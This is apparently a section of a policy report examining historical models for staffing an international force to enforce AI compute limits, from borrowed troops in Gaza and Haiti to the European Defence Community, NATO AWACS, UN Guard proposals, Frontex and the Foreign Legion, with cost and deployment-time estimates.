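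Most of the delay was political. Israel approved only a limited trial, on 29 November, and said that the force's one mission was to disarm Hamas. But American officials had said a year earlier that the force would not fight Hamas, and its rules require the troops to operate defensively and avoid conflict with the Israeli army (National Herald's *US general says 500 troops could deploy to Gaza within 60 days*). The Security Council had authorised "all necessary measures", which include force, but each contributor still had to decide how much of that permission its soldiers would use. Similarly, if an AI council authorised troops to disable a defended data centre, its members might send troops only to guard the road outside.

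### The Gang Suppression Force in Haiti

Haiti's government wanted foreign troops, which removed one obstacle to sending them. Gangs control about 90% of the capital, Port-au-Prince. A Kenyan-led mission had been trying to help the police since 2024, but it had only about 1,000 of its planned 2,500 personnel. In September 2025 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2793 to replace it with a Gang Suppression Force of 5,550 that has the power to arrest suspects.

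The first new troops, from Chad, arrived about six months later (Associated Press' *First foreign troop in new gang suppression force lands in Haiti* (2026)). Chad promised 1,500 soldiers for a year and said in April that it had already sent 400 (Associated Press' *Chad will deploy 1,500 troops to Haiti to help combat gang violence* (2026)). Kenya planned to bring its officers home gradually, after three had died (Africanews' *Chad to deploy 800 troops to Haiti's Gang Suppression Force* (2026)). Organisers had hoped to reach full strength by October 2026, but shortly before the mandate ran out on 30 September, the force had just over 1,000 people, according to Radio Generation's *Chadian troops arrive in Haiti to boost force fighting gangs*. That was about as many foreign personnel as Haiti had before the year of recruitment.

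Haiti's new force has a better funding system than the old one. A UN support office provides food, fuel, medical care, housing and aircraft, using money that all UN members must contribute. Voluntary donations still have to cover the contingents' other costs. A group of partner countries that includes the United States, Canada and Kenya sets policy, and a special representative, Jack Christofides, is in charge on the ground. But the support office could not provide soldiers, and some contingents' equipment had to be flown in at great expense.

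### How borrowed troops would suit AI enforcement

Borrowed troops can arrive quickly if a capable neighbour has prepared and wants to lead. In September 1999 militias backed by the Indonesian army were killing people in East Timor, which had just voted for independence. Under heavy international pressure, Indonesia agreed to admit foreign troops. Australia had put extra troops on alert months earlier, and the force it led landed on 20 September, five days after the Security Council authorised it.

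| Force | Time until troops arrived | Could it have stopped a hidden training run? |
|---|---|---|
| East Timor, 1999 | 5 days after authorisation | Yes with 1,000 chips, no with 10,000 |
| Saar, 1934 | 18 days after the invitation, for nearly the whole force | Only with 1,000 chips at 40% utilisation |
| Haiti, 2025–26 | About 6 months after authorisation, for the first new troops | No |
| Gaza, 2025–26 | More than a year after authorisation | No |

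The last column uses the times calculated earlier for a run to reach 10^24 FLOP (12 to 29 days for 1,000 H100s and about one to three days for 10,000). It assumes the council authorised the troops on the day the run began and leaves out any fighting. Even so, only the two fastest forces would have arrived in time, and in both cases the government most able to resist had agreed to let them in.

Guarding monitored facilities allows more time. International guards could take up their posts during the 120 days that the MIRI draft gives governments to consolidate their chips, though a force that deployed as slowly as Haiti's would still arrive late. The guards would also serve for years rather than weeks, and governments tire of long missions, as Kenya did. The host would also worry that a guard from a rival country could steal a model's weights, a risk that did not arise in the Saar. Guards from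 countries without large AI companies would pose less risk, though another government could still bribe them.

Governments could make a response unit more dependable by agreeing on its most likely missions before a crisis. A parliament might approve a short list of tasks in advance, such as escorting inspectors and securing a site with the host country's consent, and let the council deploy the unit for them without another vote. The council could pay for aircraft and crews to stand by, and run unannounced exercises to see which units turn up. Few parliaments would give advance approval for storming a defended site abroad, so a force of borrowed troops would have to wait for each government's answer before doing that.

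## Merging national units into one army

Governments can recall troops they have lent to a shared force whenever they like. Merging national units into one army makes this harder, because a country that leaves may not be able to take a working army with it. The fullest plan for such an army was the European Defence Community, which six West European governments signed in 1952 and the French parliament blocked two years later.

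### From the Pleven Plan to the treaty

After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United States pressed its allies to rearm West Germany, which had no army. Many people in France, which Germany had occupied only six years earlier, were appalled. On 24 October the French prime minister, René Pleven, offered the National Assembly an alternative. In *Statement by René Pleven on the establishment of a European army* (Pleven, 1950), he said that German divisions under a German defence ministry would sooner or later revive German militarism. He proposed a European army with its own defence minister and a common budget, in which national contingents would combine "at the level of the smallest possible unit". He said that placing national units side by side would only disguise an old-fashioned coalition.

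The plan was unequal because countries with armies could keep whatever part they did not put into the European one, while West Germany had no army. The treaty that Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed on 27 May 1952 removed much of this inequality. The U.S. Senate's *European Defense Community Treaty* (1952), an unofficial English translation, shows that members could maintain no national armed forces except troops for overseas territories, Berlin, Austria and UN missions, some warships, and a bodyguard for the head of state. Members also kept their own police forces.

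West Germany also gained from a separate convention, signed the day before the defence treaty. In it, the United States, Britain and France agreed to end most of their occupation powers once the treaty took effect.

### How the European army would have worked

The treaty's basic national unit, the *groupement*, was roughly a division, larger than the smallest possible unit Pleven had proposed. An infantry groupement had up to 13,000 soldiers in peacetime and 15,600 in war, all of one nationality. The army corps, one level higher, combined groupements from different countries under a mixed headquarters. Most soldiers would therefore have served among compatriots, while senior officers and their staffs would have worked with foreigners every day.

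The treaty kept the groupements as light as possible and gave most of their logistics to mixed formations at corps level, although each regiment or battalion in them had a single nationality. This avoided duplication, but it also meant that a groupement whose government ordered it to act alone would soon have needed supplies from an organisation that other countries helped to run.

A nine-member Commissariat would have administered the army. Its members would have served for six years, no more than two could have come from one country, and none could have taken instructions from a government. The Commissariat would have decided by majority, but the Council, made up of national ministers, would have had to agree unanimously on the total budget, each country's contribution and the length of military service. The Council would also have had to approve unanimously every commander of a groupement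 and every general commanding troops of several nationalities, so any government could have blocked an officer it distrusted.

The army would have consisted of long-service volunteers and conscripts serving at least 18 months. Governments would recruit them at first, under common principles, and the Commissariat would take over on a date the governments agreed. Soldiers would wear one uniform and, once the governments had ratified it, follow one disciplinary code. They would owe loyalty to the Community and obedience to European commanders of any nationality. But officers would compete for promotion, up to divisional general, only within their own national contingent, so ambitious officers would have reason to care what their compatriots thought of them.

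The treaty's language rules left translation to the higher headquarters, which would send orders in the receiving unit's language and accept reports in the language of the unit that wrote them. Radio procedure and codes would use a common auxiliary language, which the treaty did not name.

Members would pay into a single budget. A government more than three days late would owe 10% interest and any extra costs the delay caused. The UN charges no interest on late dues.

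The treaty also barred anyone in the six countries from making, importing or exporting war material without a licence from the Commissariat, whose agents could inspect factories. The Community's court could fine an offender up to 50 times the value of the goods. A limits agreement could license AI chips in much the same way, whether or not it had an army.

The question of who would command the army hardly arose, because NATO already had a Supreme Commander, an American general. The Community would raise, train and pay the troops, but they would be at his disposal as soon as they were ready, and he would command them in war. Member states would still decide whether to mobilise. A government could take back part of its contingent to deal with disturbances at home simply by asking the Commissariat and informing the Council. The treaty was to last 50 years and had no clause that let a member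 leave.

### Why the French Assembly stopped it

Four of the six countries that signed the European Defence Community treaty had ratified it by 1954, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Treaty establishing the European Defence Community*. Italy was waiting for France. On 30 August that year, the French National Assembly voted 319 to 264 for a procedural motion that ended the debate without a vote on the treaty itself. The prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, did not stake his government on the result.

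In August 1954, the French National Assembly rejected the European Defence Community, a plan to merge national units into one European army. Historians give several explanations, each with some evidence. Many deputies could not accept German soldiers in any uniform so soon after the war. Others, especially the followers of Charles de Gaulle, objected to dissolving the French army. The threat that had prompted the plan also seemed smaller, since Stalin had died in March 1953 and the Korean War had stopped that July.

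France was also fighting to keep Indochina, and the treaty would have restricted the troops it could use there. France could have kept separate forces for its colonies only if they did not compromise its contribution in Europe, and moving European Defence troops to a colonial emergency would have required the agreement of NATO's Supreme Commander. In some Council votes a country's weight would have depended on its share of the Community's money and soldiers, so every battalion France kept in Asia would have reduced its influence relative to West Germany, which had no colonies. But the Indochina war ended in July 1954, five weeks before the vote. If the war had been the main obstacle, support for the treaty should have been recovering by then.

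A later vote helps to separate the other explanations. In October 1954 the allies agreed that West Germany would join NATO with a national army, and in late December the same French Assembly narrowly approved. Fear of German soldiers and a weaker sense of the Soviet threat would both have counted against this agreement too. The biggest difference for France was that its own army stayed French, which suggests that sovereignty mattered most. But the comparison is imperfect, because Britain, which had stayed out of the Defence Community, now promised to keep troops on the Continent, and many deputies believed that their allies would rearm West Germany whatever France did.

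Pleven had wanted to constrain a future German army without giving up the French one. The European Defence Community treaty treated the two countries equally, which made it acceptable to West Germany but much harder for France to accept. The equal limits in the MIRI draft could be hard for the United States and China to accept for the same reason, and with a merged enforcement force both governments would also have to give up control of some soldiers.

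### A nuclear fleet with mixed crews

The next attempt mixed nationalities much more thoroughly. In December 1960 the American Secretary of State, Christian Herter, suggested giving NATO five submarines with 80 Polaris nuclear missiles if the Europeans could agree on how to manage them. This grew into the Multilateral Force, a proposed fleet that several NATO countries would own, pay for and crew together. *The Multilateral Force debates* (Kustnetsov, 2004) explains that its purpose was political. The United States would still have held about 95% of NATO's nuclear weapons, but the fleet would have given West Germany a share in nuclear defence and less reason to build its own bomb.

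In 1963 President Kennedy's administration replaced the submarines with 25 surface ships, each carrying eight missiles. Time's *Multibafflement* said the ships would have little strategic value. Crews of mixed nationality would make it hard for any one country to take a ship and its missiles.

Under Kennedy's guidelines, a committee of the participating governments could fire the missiles only by unanimous vote. The West Germans worried that other Europeans could then veto the defence of German territory, but Chancellor Konrad Adenauer accepted the terms in April 1963, including the need for American consent. The terms would have let West Germany stop a launch but not order one. In a conversation published by the National Security Archive, the British defence secretary, Denis Healey, wondered to his American counterpart, Robert McNamara, whether the Germans had misunderstood how willing the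 United States was to give up its veto.

### The trial aboard USS Claude V. Ricketts

The US Navy tested whether sailors from several countries could serve as one crew on a guided-missile destroyer, the USS *Biddle*, soon renamed *Claude V. Ricketts*. The trial ran from June 1964 to the end of 1965. *Mixed Manning Demonstration Was a Success*, a favourable 2006 magazine article available on The Big Nickel, a website about the ship, reports that half the crew was American, with 10 officers and 164 sailors. The others came from West Germany, Italy, Greece, Britain, the Netherlands and, according to the site's history of the ship, briefly Turkey. The captain and his deputy were both American.

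No nation was supposed to provide more than 40% of any department. That rule can't have held everywhere, because Americans made up half the crew. Even so, men of different nations worked and lived closely together. An Italian officer might be in charge of the bridge, with a Dutch deputy, a German at the helm and a British boatswain's mate. Sailors slept near the people they worked with, and Stars and Stripes (1964), the American military newspaper, reported that men of seven nations shared some living quarters.

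Everyone worked in English. The foreign sailors trained in their own countries and at US Navy schools, then spent several weeks alongside the Americans they were replacing. As a compromise, the captain handled disciplinary cases together with the senior officer from the offender's country. Each navy set its own pay, so sailors doing similar jobs could earn different amounts. Some received a few extra cents a day because American ships did not allow the alcohol they would have had at home.

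Morale seems to have been good, but the published evidence is thin. When the ship returned from five months in the Mediterranean in July 1965, its captain, Thomas Fortson, said he was even more convinced that mixed manning was feasible. The Press' *Mixed-Manning "Feasible"* (1965) inferred from the crew's "obvious high spirits" that there were no morale problems, but this is weak evidence because sailors are usually cheerful when they come home. The Secretary of the Navy, Paul Nitze, whose department had run the trial, declared that it had fully achieved its objective. Neither The Press nor The Big Nickel gives figures for offences or for sailors who asked to leave. The historian Priest, in *'In Common Cause'* (2005), also considers the trial a success but finds inherent long-term disadvantages in running a ship this way.

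The trial was also an easy test in some respects. The ship belonged to one navy, which supplied its captain and its procedures. It carried no Polaris missiles and saw no combat, so the crew never had to act on an order that one of their governments opposed.

The plan for a Multilateral Force was failing even as its trial succeeded. In December 1964, six months after the trial began, President Johnson dropped the deadline for an agreement and stopped pressing the Europeans. According to Kustnetsov, France had threatened to leave NATO and disrupt the Common Market if West Germany joined the force. Britain thought the fleet was expensive and likely to increase German interest in nuclear weapons, and proposed instead a force built mainly around national aircraft and submarines. The Spectator (1964) advised the British government to play for time until the project collapsed. The U.S. State Department's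 official history concludes that the idea never had widespread support.

The Soviet Union also objected to any German share in nuclear weapons, and many American and British officials came to prefer a non-proliferation treaty. The sailors had shown that they could run a ship together, but their governments could not agree on a reason to do so. NATO eventually set up a Nuclear Planning Group, in which allies discuss nuclear policy without owning or crewing the weapons together.

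### Merged forces that work

NATO has flown aircraft with multinational crews since the 1980s. Its AWACS (Airborne Warning and Control System) aircraft are large radar planes that track other aircraft and direct fighters. The alliance itself owns 14 of them and bases most of its operation at Geilenkirchen in Germany. They are registered in Luxembourg, which had no air force when the programme began. People from more than a dozen countries train and fly together.

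Governments still decide whether their own people may take part. In 2011 Germany abstained when the Security Council authorised force in Libya, and it then withdrew its crew members, roughly a third of the total, from AWACS flights over the Mediterranean. The flights continued because allies filled the empty seats, and Germany sent crew members to AWACS missions over Afghanistan to relieve some of the pressure. Germans had also flown in AWACS aircraft protecting Turkey during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and in 2008 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the government should have asked parliament first.

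The Franco-German Brigade, founded in 1989, has about 5,000 soldiers. The two countries take turns providing its commander, and its headquarters and supply battalion are mixed, but its combat battalions are national. In 2018 French and German soldiers from the brigade served in Mali at the same time. The French joined a French operation that hunted jihadists, while the Germans served with UN peacekeepers and a European training mission. Their jobs differed because the two governments had different ideas about what the brigade's soldiers should risk.

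The Dutch army has gone further, placing all three of its combat brigades in German divisions between 2014 and 2023. The Netherlands scrapped its tank force in 2011 to save money, but later regained some tanks through a battalion of Dutch and German soldiers in northern Germany. The battalion belongs to a Dutch brigade within a German division, and some of its Dutch crews operate German-owned tanks. The Dutch government still decides whether Dutch soldiers go to war, and it informs parliament before sending them on most missions abroad.

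| Force | What was combined | What stayed national |
|---|---|---|
| European Defence Community (never formed) | Corps headquarters, most supply, budget, uniform, training | Units of up to about 13,000 soldiers, recruitment at first, mobilisation |
| USS *Claude V. Ricketts* | The crew, including watches and sleeping quarters | Pay rates and a say in discipline |
| NATO AWACS | Aircraft, base, crews and running costs | Permission for crew members to join a mission |
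| Franco-German Brigade | Headquarters and supply battalion | Combat battalions, military law, the decision to deploy |
| Dutch brigades in German divisions | Divisional headquarters, exercises, a tank battalion | Most battalions, discipline, budgets, the decision to deploy |

The three forces that exist today leave every government free to keep its soldiers at home. They also save members money or provide equipment they could not easily afford alone, such as a radar fleet or tanks. An enforcement force could similarly offer poorer countries helicopters and specialist equipment. The United States and China already have both, so they would gain much less.

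### Proposals for a European army since 2025

Doubts about American protection have revived the idea of a European army. In February 2025 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, told the Munich Security Conference that the time had come to create the "armed forces of Europe". In January 2026 Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, suggested a standing European force of 100,000 troops, about as many as the United States then had in Europe. He argued that the United States would be weaker if it had 50 state armies instead of a single federal one.

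Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, replied that a separate European army would duplicate what the alliance already does and that Vladimir Putin would love it. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, feared that two chains of command would confuse soldiers in a crisis. These objections apply most strongly to a new army that would exist alongside the national ones and compete with them for recruits and equipment. A merged army would compete less, but governments would have to give up more control.

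Federico Fabbrini, a law professor at Dublin City University, has proposed reviving the 1952 treaty. Cliffipedia's *Treaty establishing the European Defence Community*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, cites his work from 2024 and a 2025 contribution by Sylvie Goulard, a former French defence minister. Fabbrini argues that the four ratifications still count and that France's parliament only postponed its decision in 1954. If so, France and Italy could ratify the treaty and bring it into force without waiting for all 27 EU members. Other European states could then ask to join.

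The text of the treaty partly supports him. It takes effect when the last signatory ratifies, and it sets no deadline for that. If any signatory had not ratified after six months, the governments that had were supposed to consult one another about what to do.

But in 1954 those governments agreed on a different arrangement, a German national army inside NATO, so a court might find that they had abandoned the old treaty. Germany's Constitutional Court could be another obstacle, because it ruled in 2009 that parliament's power to approve armed missions must survive further European integration.

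Parts of the treaty are also out of date. France has had nuclear weapons since 1960, but the treaty would put their production under the Commissariat's licensing system, and the treaty's list of permitted national forces has no obvious place for a nuclear arsenal. The 18-month minimum for conscripts would be unwelcome in countries that have abolished conscription, although the Council could change it unanimously. People who want Europe to depend less on the United States would find it most awkward that the army would be at the disposal of NATO's Supreme Commander, who is still an American. The members could amend all of this, but they would then be negotiating most of a new treaty, and the old ratifications would save them little work.

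### Merging the forces of rivals

The European Defence Community is the most relevant of these cases to a force that includes the United States and China, because its members did not all trust one another. It was meant partly to control West Germany, a recent enemy. But West Germany was disarmed and partly occupied, wanted to regain its sovereignty, and feared the same Soviet army as its neighbours did. China and the United States each have a large army, and each regards the other as the main threat. Fear of superintelligence could give them a shared reason to cooperate, but only if both governments believed the danger was real.

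Secrecy would also be a problem. The *Ricketts* trial worked partly because the Americans were willing to train foreign sailors on one of their newest ships. They would not do this for Chinese sailors, and since 1999 American law has restricted military exchanges that could expose China's armed forces to advanced American methods. China has similar reasons to keep Americans away from its equipment. A mixed unit would have to use ordinary vehicles, radios and weapons that neither side minded showing the other, or buy its equipment from a third country.

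Rival powers have nevertheless run joint patrols. From 1945 to 1955, when American, Soviet, British and French troops occupied Vienna, military police from all four powers patrolled the city centre together, often four to a jeep. They continued through the Berlin blockade and the Korean War. The work was simple and required no advanced weapons, and each power wanted to see what the others were doing.

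Guarding a monitored facility is similar work. If an American, a Chinese and a neutral guard had to be present whenever anyone moved chips through the gate, a government that wanted to smuggle some out would have to bribe or deceive the other two guards. Doubling the number of guards at each post across 200 sites, from the earlier estimate of 4,000 to 8,000, would add about $360 million a year at $90,000 per guard. Judging by the mixed crews on AWACS and the *Ricketts*, the guards would probably need at least a common working language and several weeks of joint training.

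Response troops are harder to mix because they have to act even when one government objects. Suppose a 200-person unit has 40 soldiers from each of five countries. If each country forms its own platoon and one government withdraws its soldiers, the other four platoons remain intact. If every ten-person team instead has two soldiers from each country, all 20 teams lose two members, and a team that loses its only medic or its only specialist in shutting down power systems may have to stay behind.

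Training two people from different countries for every essential job can reduce this risk. Doing this for every post in the 1,000-strong response force would add 1,000 people, at a cost of $90 million a year while they were deployed. Duplicating only the specialists would be cheaper. If neither the United States nor China is to have a veto over operations, neither should be the only source of any skill the unit needs.

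The supply rules of 1952 also suggest a way to stop a country from misusing its platoon. Neutral members could own and fly the aircraft, and a mixed staff could control the fuel and ammunition. A platoon could then refuse a mission but would struggle to carry out one of its own. The neutral countries could veto an operation by withholding their pilots, so the force would need aircraft from more than one of them.

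Delay would endanger any treaty that created such a force. Almost four years passed between Pleven's speech and the vote in Paris, and by then the fear that had prompted his plan had faded. Support for AI limits could fade just as quickly if no disaster followed a warning. Governments could begin without a merged army by placing mixed guard teams at a few facilities whose owners agreed to have them. They could then negotiate about response troops once the guards had worked together for a year or two.

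## Recruiting soldiers directly

Lent and merged forces both depend on governments that can keep their soldiers at home. If the international body hired its own soldiers, no parliament would vote on sending them and no minister could recall them. Brian Urquhart, a former UN under-secretary-general, proposed such a force in the New York Review of Books in June 1993, during the war in Bosnia. He argued that few governments would risk their troops in a violent conflict that did not threaten their countries, and that volunteers who had accepted the danger could go instead.

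### What the employer would have to supply

When a government lends soldiers to an international body, it has already trained them, can prosecute them and will pay their pensions. An international body that recruits its own soldiers must do all of this itself.

*Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020) lists what a very large UN force would need. Most recruits would be no older than 35. They would sign up for four to eight years and declare loyalty to the UN. After two full terms they could choose a country to live in and take its nationality, which would matter to anyone whose own government resented the service. The UN would lease bases around the world, make its own weapons and have the right to cross any country's territory.

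The force would also need courts. When a soldier in a UN peacekeeping contingent commits a crime today, only the country that sent him can prosecute. Lopez-Claros and colleagues propose that the UN try its own soldiers for offences in the areas it leases, so someone would have to write a criminal code, appoint judges and find prisons. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia sent its convicts to prisons in countries that agreed to hold them.

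An AI enforcement force would be small enough to buy its weapons and charter some of its aircraft. Intelligence would be harder to buy. Companies sell satellite images, but information from informants and intercepted messages comes mostly from governments, which could withhold it or share only what suited them. A limits agreement would also have to require its parties to let their citizens enlist, because some countries punish people who join a foreign force.

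### Plans between the world wars

David Davies (later Lord Davies), a Welsh Liberal politician, published an early design for an international police force in his 1930 book *The Problem of the Twentieth Century*. The force would have sole control of the weapons developed since 1914, such as tanks, bombers and poison gas. National armies would keep only older weapons, so even a fairly small police force could defeat them.

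André Tardieu, the French war minister, put a related idea to the disarmament conference in Geneva in February 1932. He proposed that countries set aside their most powerful weapons, including heavy bombers, for use only on the League of Nations' orders, and that the League's Council control an international police force. Albert Einstein welcomed the plan that November but wanted to change how the force would be recruited. Lopez-Claros and colleagues recount that he objected to national units that depended on their own governments and thought both the soldiers and their officers should be of mixed nationality.

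The French plan would have required governments to rewrite the League's Covenant, and the major powers refused. France also had an interest in the plan, because an international force would have helped hold Germany to the restrictions of the 1919 peace treaty. Germany left both the conference and the League in 1933.

### Trygve Lie's UN Guard

The fighting in Palestine in 1948 led to the first serious attempt to hire individuals. In April France suggested a police corps of 500 to 800 volunteers to protect Jerusalem. According to *Arab Nations May Invade Palestine by Saturday* (1948), a news report, it might have included at least 100 New York policemen, but the Western powers wanted to keep Russians out. In June the UN's first secretary-general, Trygve Lie, sent 49 guards to help supervise a truce. Each carried a revolver, making them the first armed UN force (Associated Press' *Armed U.N.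 Force Off for Palestine* (1948)). On 17 September Jewish extremists murdered the UN mediator, Count Folke Bernadotte.

Eleven days later Lie asked the General Assembly for a permanent UN Guard. The United Nations (1948) report on his plan describes 300 full-time guards and 500 reservists, who would stay at home on a small retainer until he called them. Lie preferred fit men aged 22 to 30 without dependants. They would protect UN staff and buildings, patrol places that a truce had made neutral and watch over polling stations. They would carry light weapons but could not arrest anyone or carry out military enforcement. The host country would have to consent to anything beyond protecting the UN's own people and property.

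A US State Department paper recommended backing Lie's idea, with a guard of 300 to 500 men recruited as individuals, so Urquhart overstated the opposition when he later wrote that the idea had won no governmental support. But the Soviet Union and its allies opposed the plan as a breach of the Charter, and other governments had doubts about the cost. In April 1949 the General Assembly referred it to a special committee (United Nations, 1949). The Assembly eventually approved a Field Service of up to 300 people, who mainly drove vehicles, operated radios and guarded premises.

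### A UN army for a disarmed world

The next plans were much larger because they assumed that countries would give up their armies. In *World peace through world law* (1958), the American lawyers Clark and Sohn redrafted the UN Charter to make this possible. National forces would disband in steps over ten years, an elected General Assembly would replace the Security Council as the main authority on peace, and only the UN would have an army (Baratta, in *The Clark-Sohn Plan*). Lopez-Claros and colleagues draw on Clark and Sohn for a rule that would suit AI enforcement. If a country ran a prohibited installation, the force would occupy the installation and destroy it only if nothing else could stop the illegal work.

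The United States government adopted a similar goal in *Freedom From War* (1961), a State Department plan for disarmament in three stages. In the first, American and Soviet forces would shrink to 2.1 million people each. A permanent UN Peace Force would be set up in the second stage and grow until, in the third, no state had the military power to challenge it. But governments would provide "agreed manpower" for the force, which could mean national contingents, so the plan did not clearly call for direct recruitment.

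American and Soviet negotiators agreed on principles for general disarmament that September. Baratta blames the failure to go further on national insecurity, the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's assassination and the Vietnam War. The plan also had a basic difficulty, because each superpower would have had to disarm before it knew whether the new force would be strong and impartial enough to protect it.

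### Smaller forces after the Cold War

Urquhart returned to a force closer to Lie's in size, proposing about 5,000 light infantry under the Security Council's authority and the secretary-general's day-to-day direction. They would fight militias early in a conflict, before a large army was needed, and would not normally face a state's armed forces. While the UN was recruiting, volunteers from national armies could serve for limited periods with their governments' permission.

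As a presidential candidate, Bill Clinton had also proposed a dedicated UN force, but his administration backed away from the idea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A U.N. Rapid Reaction Force?*. By January 1995 Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali was asking only for battalions that would wait in their own countries.

In 2006 Urquhart and others published a plan for a UN Emergency Peace Service that could reach the scene of a genocide within 48 hours. Lee reported in *At the UN, a Commando Unit to Quickly Stop Genocide is Proposed* that the UN would hire the service's members individually. Peter Langille, a Canadian researcher, has since proposed a version with 13,500 soldiers, police officers and civilians. A Fletcher School article attributes the lack of progress on all these plans to a deep reluctance to give the UN such power.

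| Design | Size | Cost at the time | Recruitment | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Guard, 1948 | 300 permanent, 500 in reserve | Up to $4 million | Individuals hired as UN staff | Protect UN missions and neutral sites, with no military enforcement |
| Clark and Sohn, second edition, 1960 | 200,000–600,000 full-time, 600,000–1,200,000 in reserve | Yearly budget set by the General Assembly | Individual volunteers | Keep the peace and enforce disarmament |
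| *Freedom From War*, 1961 | Not given | Not given | "Agreed manpower" from states | Stop aggression in a disarmed world |
| Urquhart, 1993 | 5,000 | About $380 million a year | Individual volunteers, at first from national armies | Stop militias early in a conflict |
| UN Emergency Peace Service, 2006 | 12,000 | $2 billion to start, then $900 million a year | Individuals hired one by one | Stop genocide at its start |

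### Objections to a standing force

Urquhart's estimate comes to $76,000 a year per soldier. Gareth Evans, then Australia's foreign minister, replied in the New York Review of Books that 5,000 combat troops would normally need about 15,000 people to support them, and that up to half the combat troops would be unavailable much of the time. He put the cost at well over $1 billion a year, or more than $200,000 per combat soldier. Urquhart's figure was lower partly because he counted on cheap surplus equipment and on national armies for air support and logistics. Lopez-Claros and colleagues, whose force would have to supply itself, estimate $150 billion for 800,000 soldiers, or $187,500 each.

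Evans's ratios make a small AI force look expensive too. To keep 1,000 response troops available, the employer would have to hire 2,000, and three support staff for each soldier would bring the total to 8,000 people. At the $90,000 per person used in the earlier estimates, they would cost $720 million a year. The true cost would probably be lower, because a unit that enters a building and leaves needs less support than one that stays for months. Even so, the support staff could easily outnumber the soldiers. In *Vital Force* (Project on Defense Alternatives, 1995), Conetta and Knight proposed a UN Legion whose specialist companies for signals, intelligence, military police and civil affairs would add 600 people to a field headquarters, before counting any infantry.

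Supporters reply that acting early is cheaper. The Bush School of Government and Public Service's *Creating a Rapid Reaction UN Peace Force* (2024) estimates that an immediate response to the Rwandan genocide might have cost $300 million, whereas the delay led to more than 800,000 deaths and billions of dollars in relief spending. But a standing force saves money only if somebody orders it to deploy. Sadruddin Aga Khan, a former UN High Commissioner for Refugees, thought that a volunteer force would be useless while the Security Council lacked the will to act.

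Robert Oakley, a former US envoy to Somalia, doubted that a mix of individual recruits could fight well together, and called the idea "militarily unworkable" without the discipline and shared outlook of the US Marines or the French Foreign Legion. He thought the UN would take many years to build these, and preferred a standing force of national battalions. Evans objected that 5,000 soldiers would have been too few in any of the conflicts Urquhart mentioned, since even the limited operation in Somalia had taken tens of thousands. Evans's objection matters less for a force enforcing AI limits, which would have a narrower job, provided that the target is a company or a criminal group.

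Transport is a bigger weakness, because a force without its own aircraft needs a government's permission to move. Buying a few aircraft and hiring crews would solve part of the problem for a unit of 200, but the aircraft would still need permission to fly over other countries. A limits agreement could require its parties to give that permission in advance.

Many people also feared that a standing UN force would be a step towards interventionism and supranational rule, as Urquhart admitted in a later New York Review of Books article. That fear was already old in the United States, where American Opinion, the publishing arm of the anti-communist John Birch Society, had reprinted *Freedom From War* and sold it as a warning at seven copies for a dollar. Urquhart answered that member governments would keep control, since only the Security Council could send the force. This should most reassure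 the five countries with a veto. If the MIRI draft's Executive Council commanded an AI force, only the United States and China would have that reassurance.

### Frontex's standing corps

The European Union's border agency, Frontex, already employs armed officers of its own. A 2019 law required it to build a standing corps of 10,000 by 2027. Frontex would hire 3,000 of them directly, and member states would lend the other 7,000, mostly for short periods. The corps began work in January 2021, and its directly hired officers became the EU's first uniformed service.

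Recruitment went more slowly than the law required. Frontex was supposed to have 1,000 officers of its own in 2021 but started that year with several hundred. By 2023 it had roughly 1,000 of the 1,500 scheduled. The first campaign drew thousands of applications for 700 posts, but selection and training took time, and some specialists were scarce. EU salaries also vary with the local cost of living, so posts in Warsaw, where Frontex has its headquarters, paid less than equivalent ones in Brussels and attracted fewer people from richer countries. At first the agency also lacked a clear legal basis for buying firearms and moving them across borders. In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed tripling the planned size of the corps to 30,000, although Frontex was still well short of the original target.

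Frontex relies on existing institutions, which spares it many of an employer's problems. Its officers have EU staff contracts and pensions. If an officer commits a crime on duty, the host country's courts treat the officer as they would a local official. The host also directs the officers' work, and they may carry weapons and use force only with its consent.

This dependence makes Frontex a good model for guards but a poor one for a raid. When thousands of migrants tried to cross from Belarus into Poland in 2021, the Polish government didn't ask for Frontex officers, so none guarded that border, even though the agency is based in Warsaw. EU governments can order a member to accept help, but if it still refuses, the main penalty is that its neighbours may bring back border checks. A limits agreement could similarly cut off the chip supply of a country that turned guards away.

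### The French Foreign Legion

The French Foreign Legion has shown since 1831 that foreigners can serve a state as effective professional soldiers. It has about 9,000 men from some 140 countries. Applicants must travel to France at their own expense and pass medical, fitness and psychological tests, followed by interviews about their past. In many years the Legion has accepted only about one in eight applicants. Recruits sign an initial five-year contract and spend about four months in basic training, where they also learn enough French to follow orders.

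The French Foreign Legion once made every recruit enlist under a new name. This is now optional, and a man who takes a new identity can later return to his own. An AI enforcement force should not copy this practice, even though it gives people a fresh start, because the force would need to know whether a guard had worked for an intelligence service or owed money to someone who wanted a model's weights.

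A legionnaire can apply for French citizenship after three years, and one wounded in combat can receive it sooner. No international organisation can offer this on its own, because only states grant citizenship. Lopez-Claros and colleagues propose offering a choice of nationality, which would therefore require every member state to accept veterans it had not selected.

Desertion has always been a problem for the Legion, especially in the first months, when some recruits find they dislike the discipline or miss their families. The Legion now treats the first six months as a trial period in which either side can end the contract. A man who leaves without permission after that breaks French military law, but France can do little if he reaches his home country. An international employer could do even less unless the parties agreed to return deserters. It might do better to let people resign with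 notice and pay a bonus only to those who complete their contracts.

The French state supplies everything else, including courts, hospitals, aircraft and most of the officers. The Legion therefore resolves Oakley's doubt about mixing nationalities, but it does not show that a body without a state's support could run such a force.

### Foreign volunteers and contractors

Ukraine tried to recruit foreigners much faster. President Zelensky announced an international legion on 27 February 2022, three days after Russia's full-scale invasion. Within about a week his foreign minister claimed almost 20,000 applicants, but far fewer served. Some arrivals had no military experience, and many left after Russian missiles hit their training base at Yavoriv on 13 March. The legion then became more selective. Ukraine could put volunteers into an existing army that was already fighting, but a new force enforcing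 AI limits would have nowhere to send untrained people. Its organisers could infer little from the number of applicants about how many soldiers they would get.

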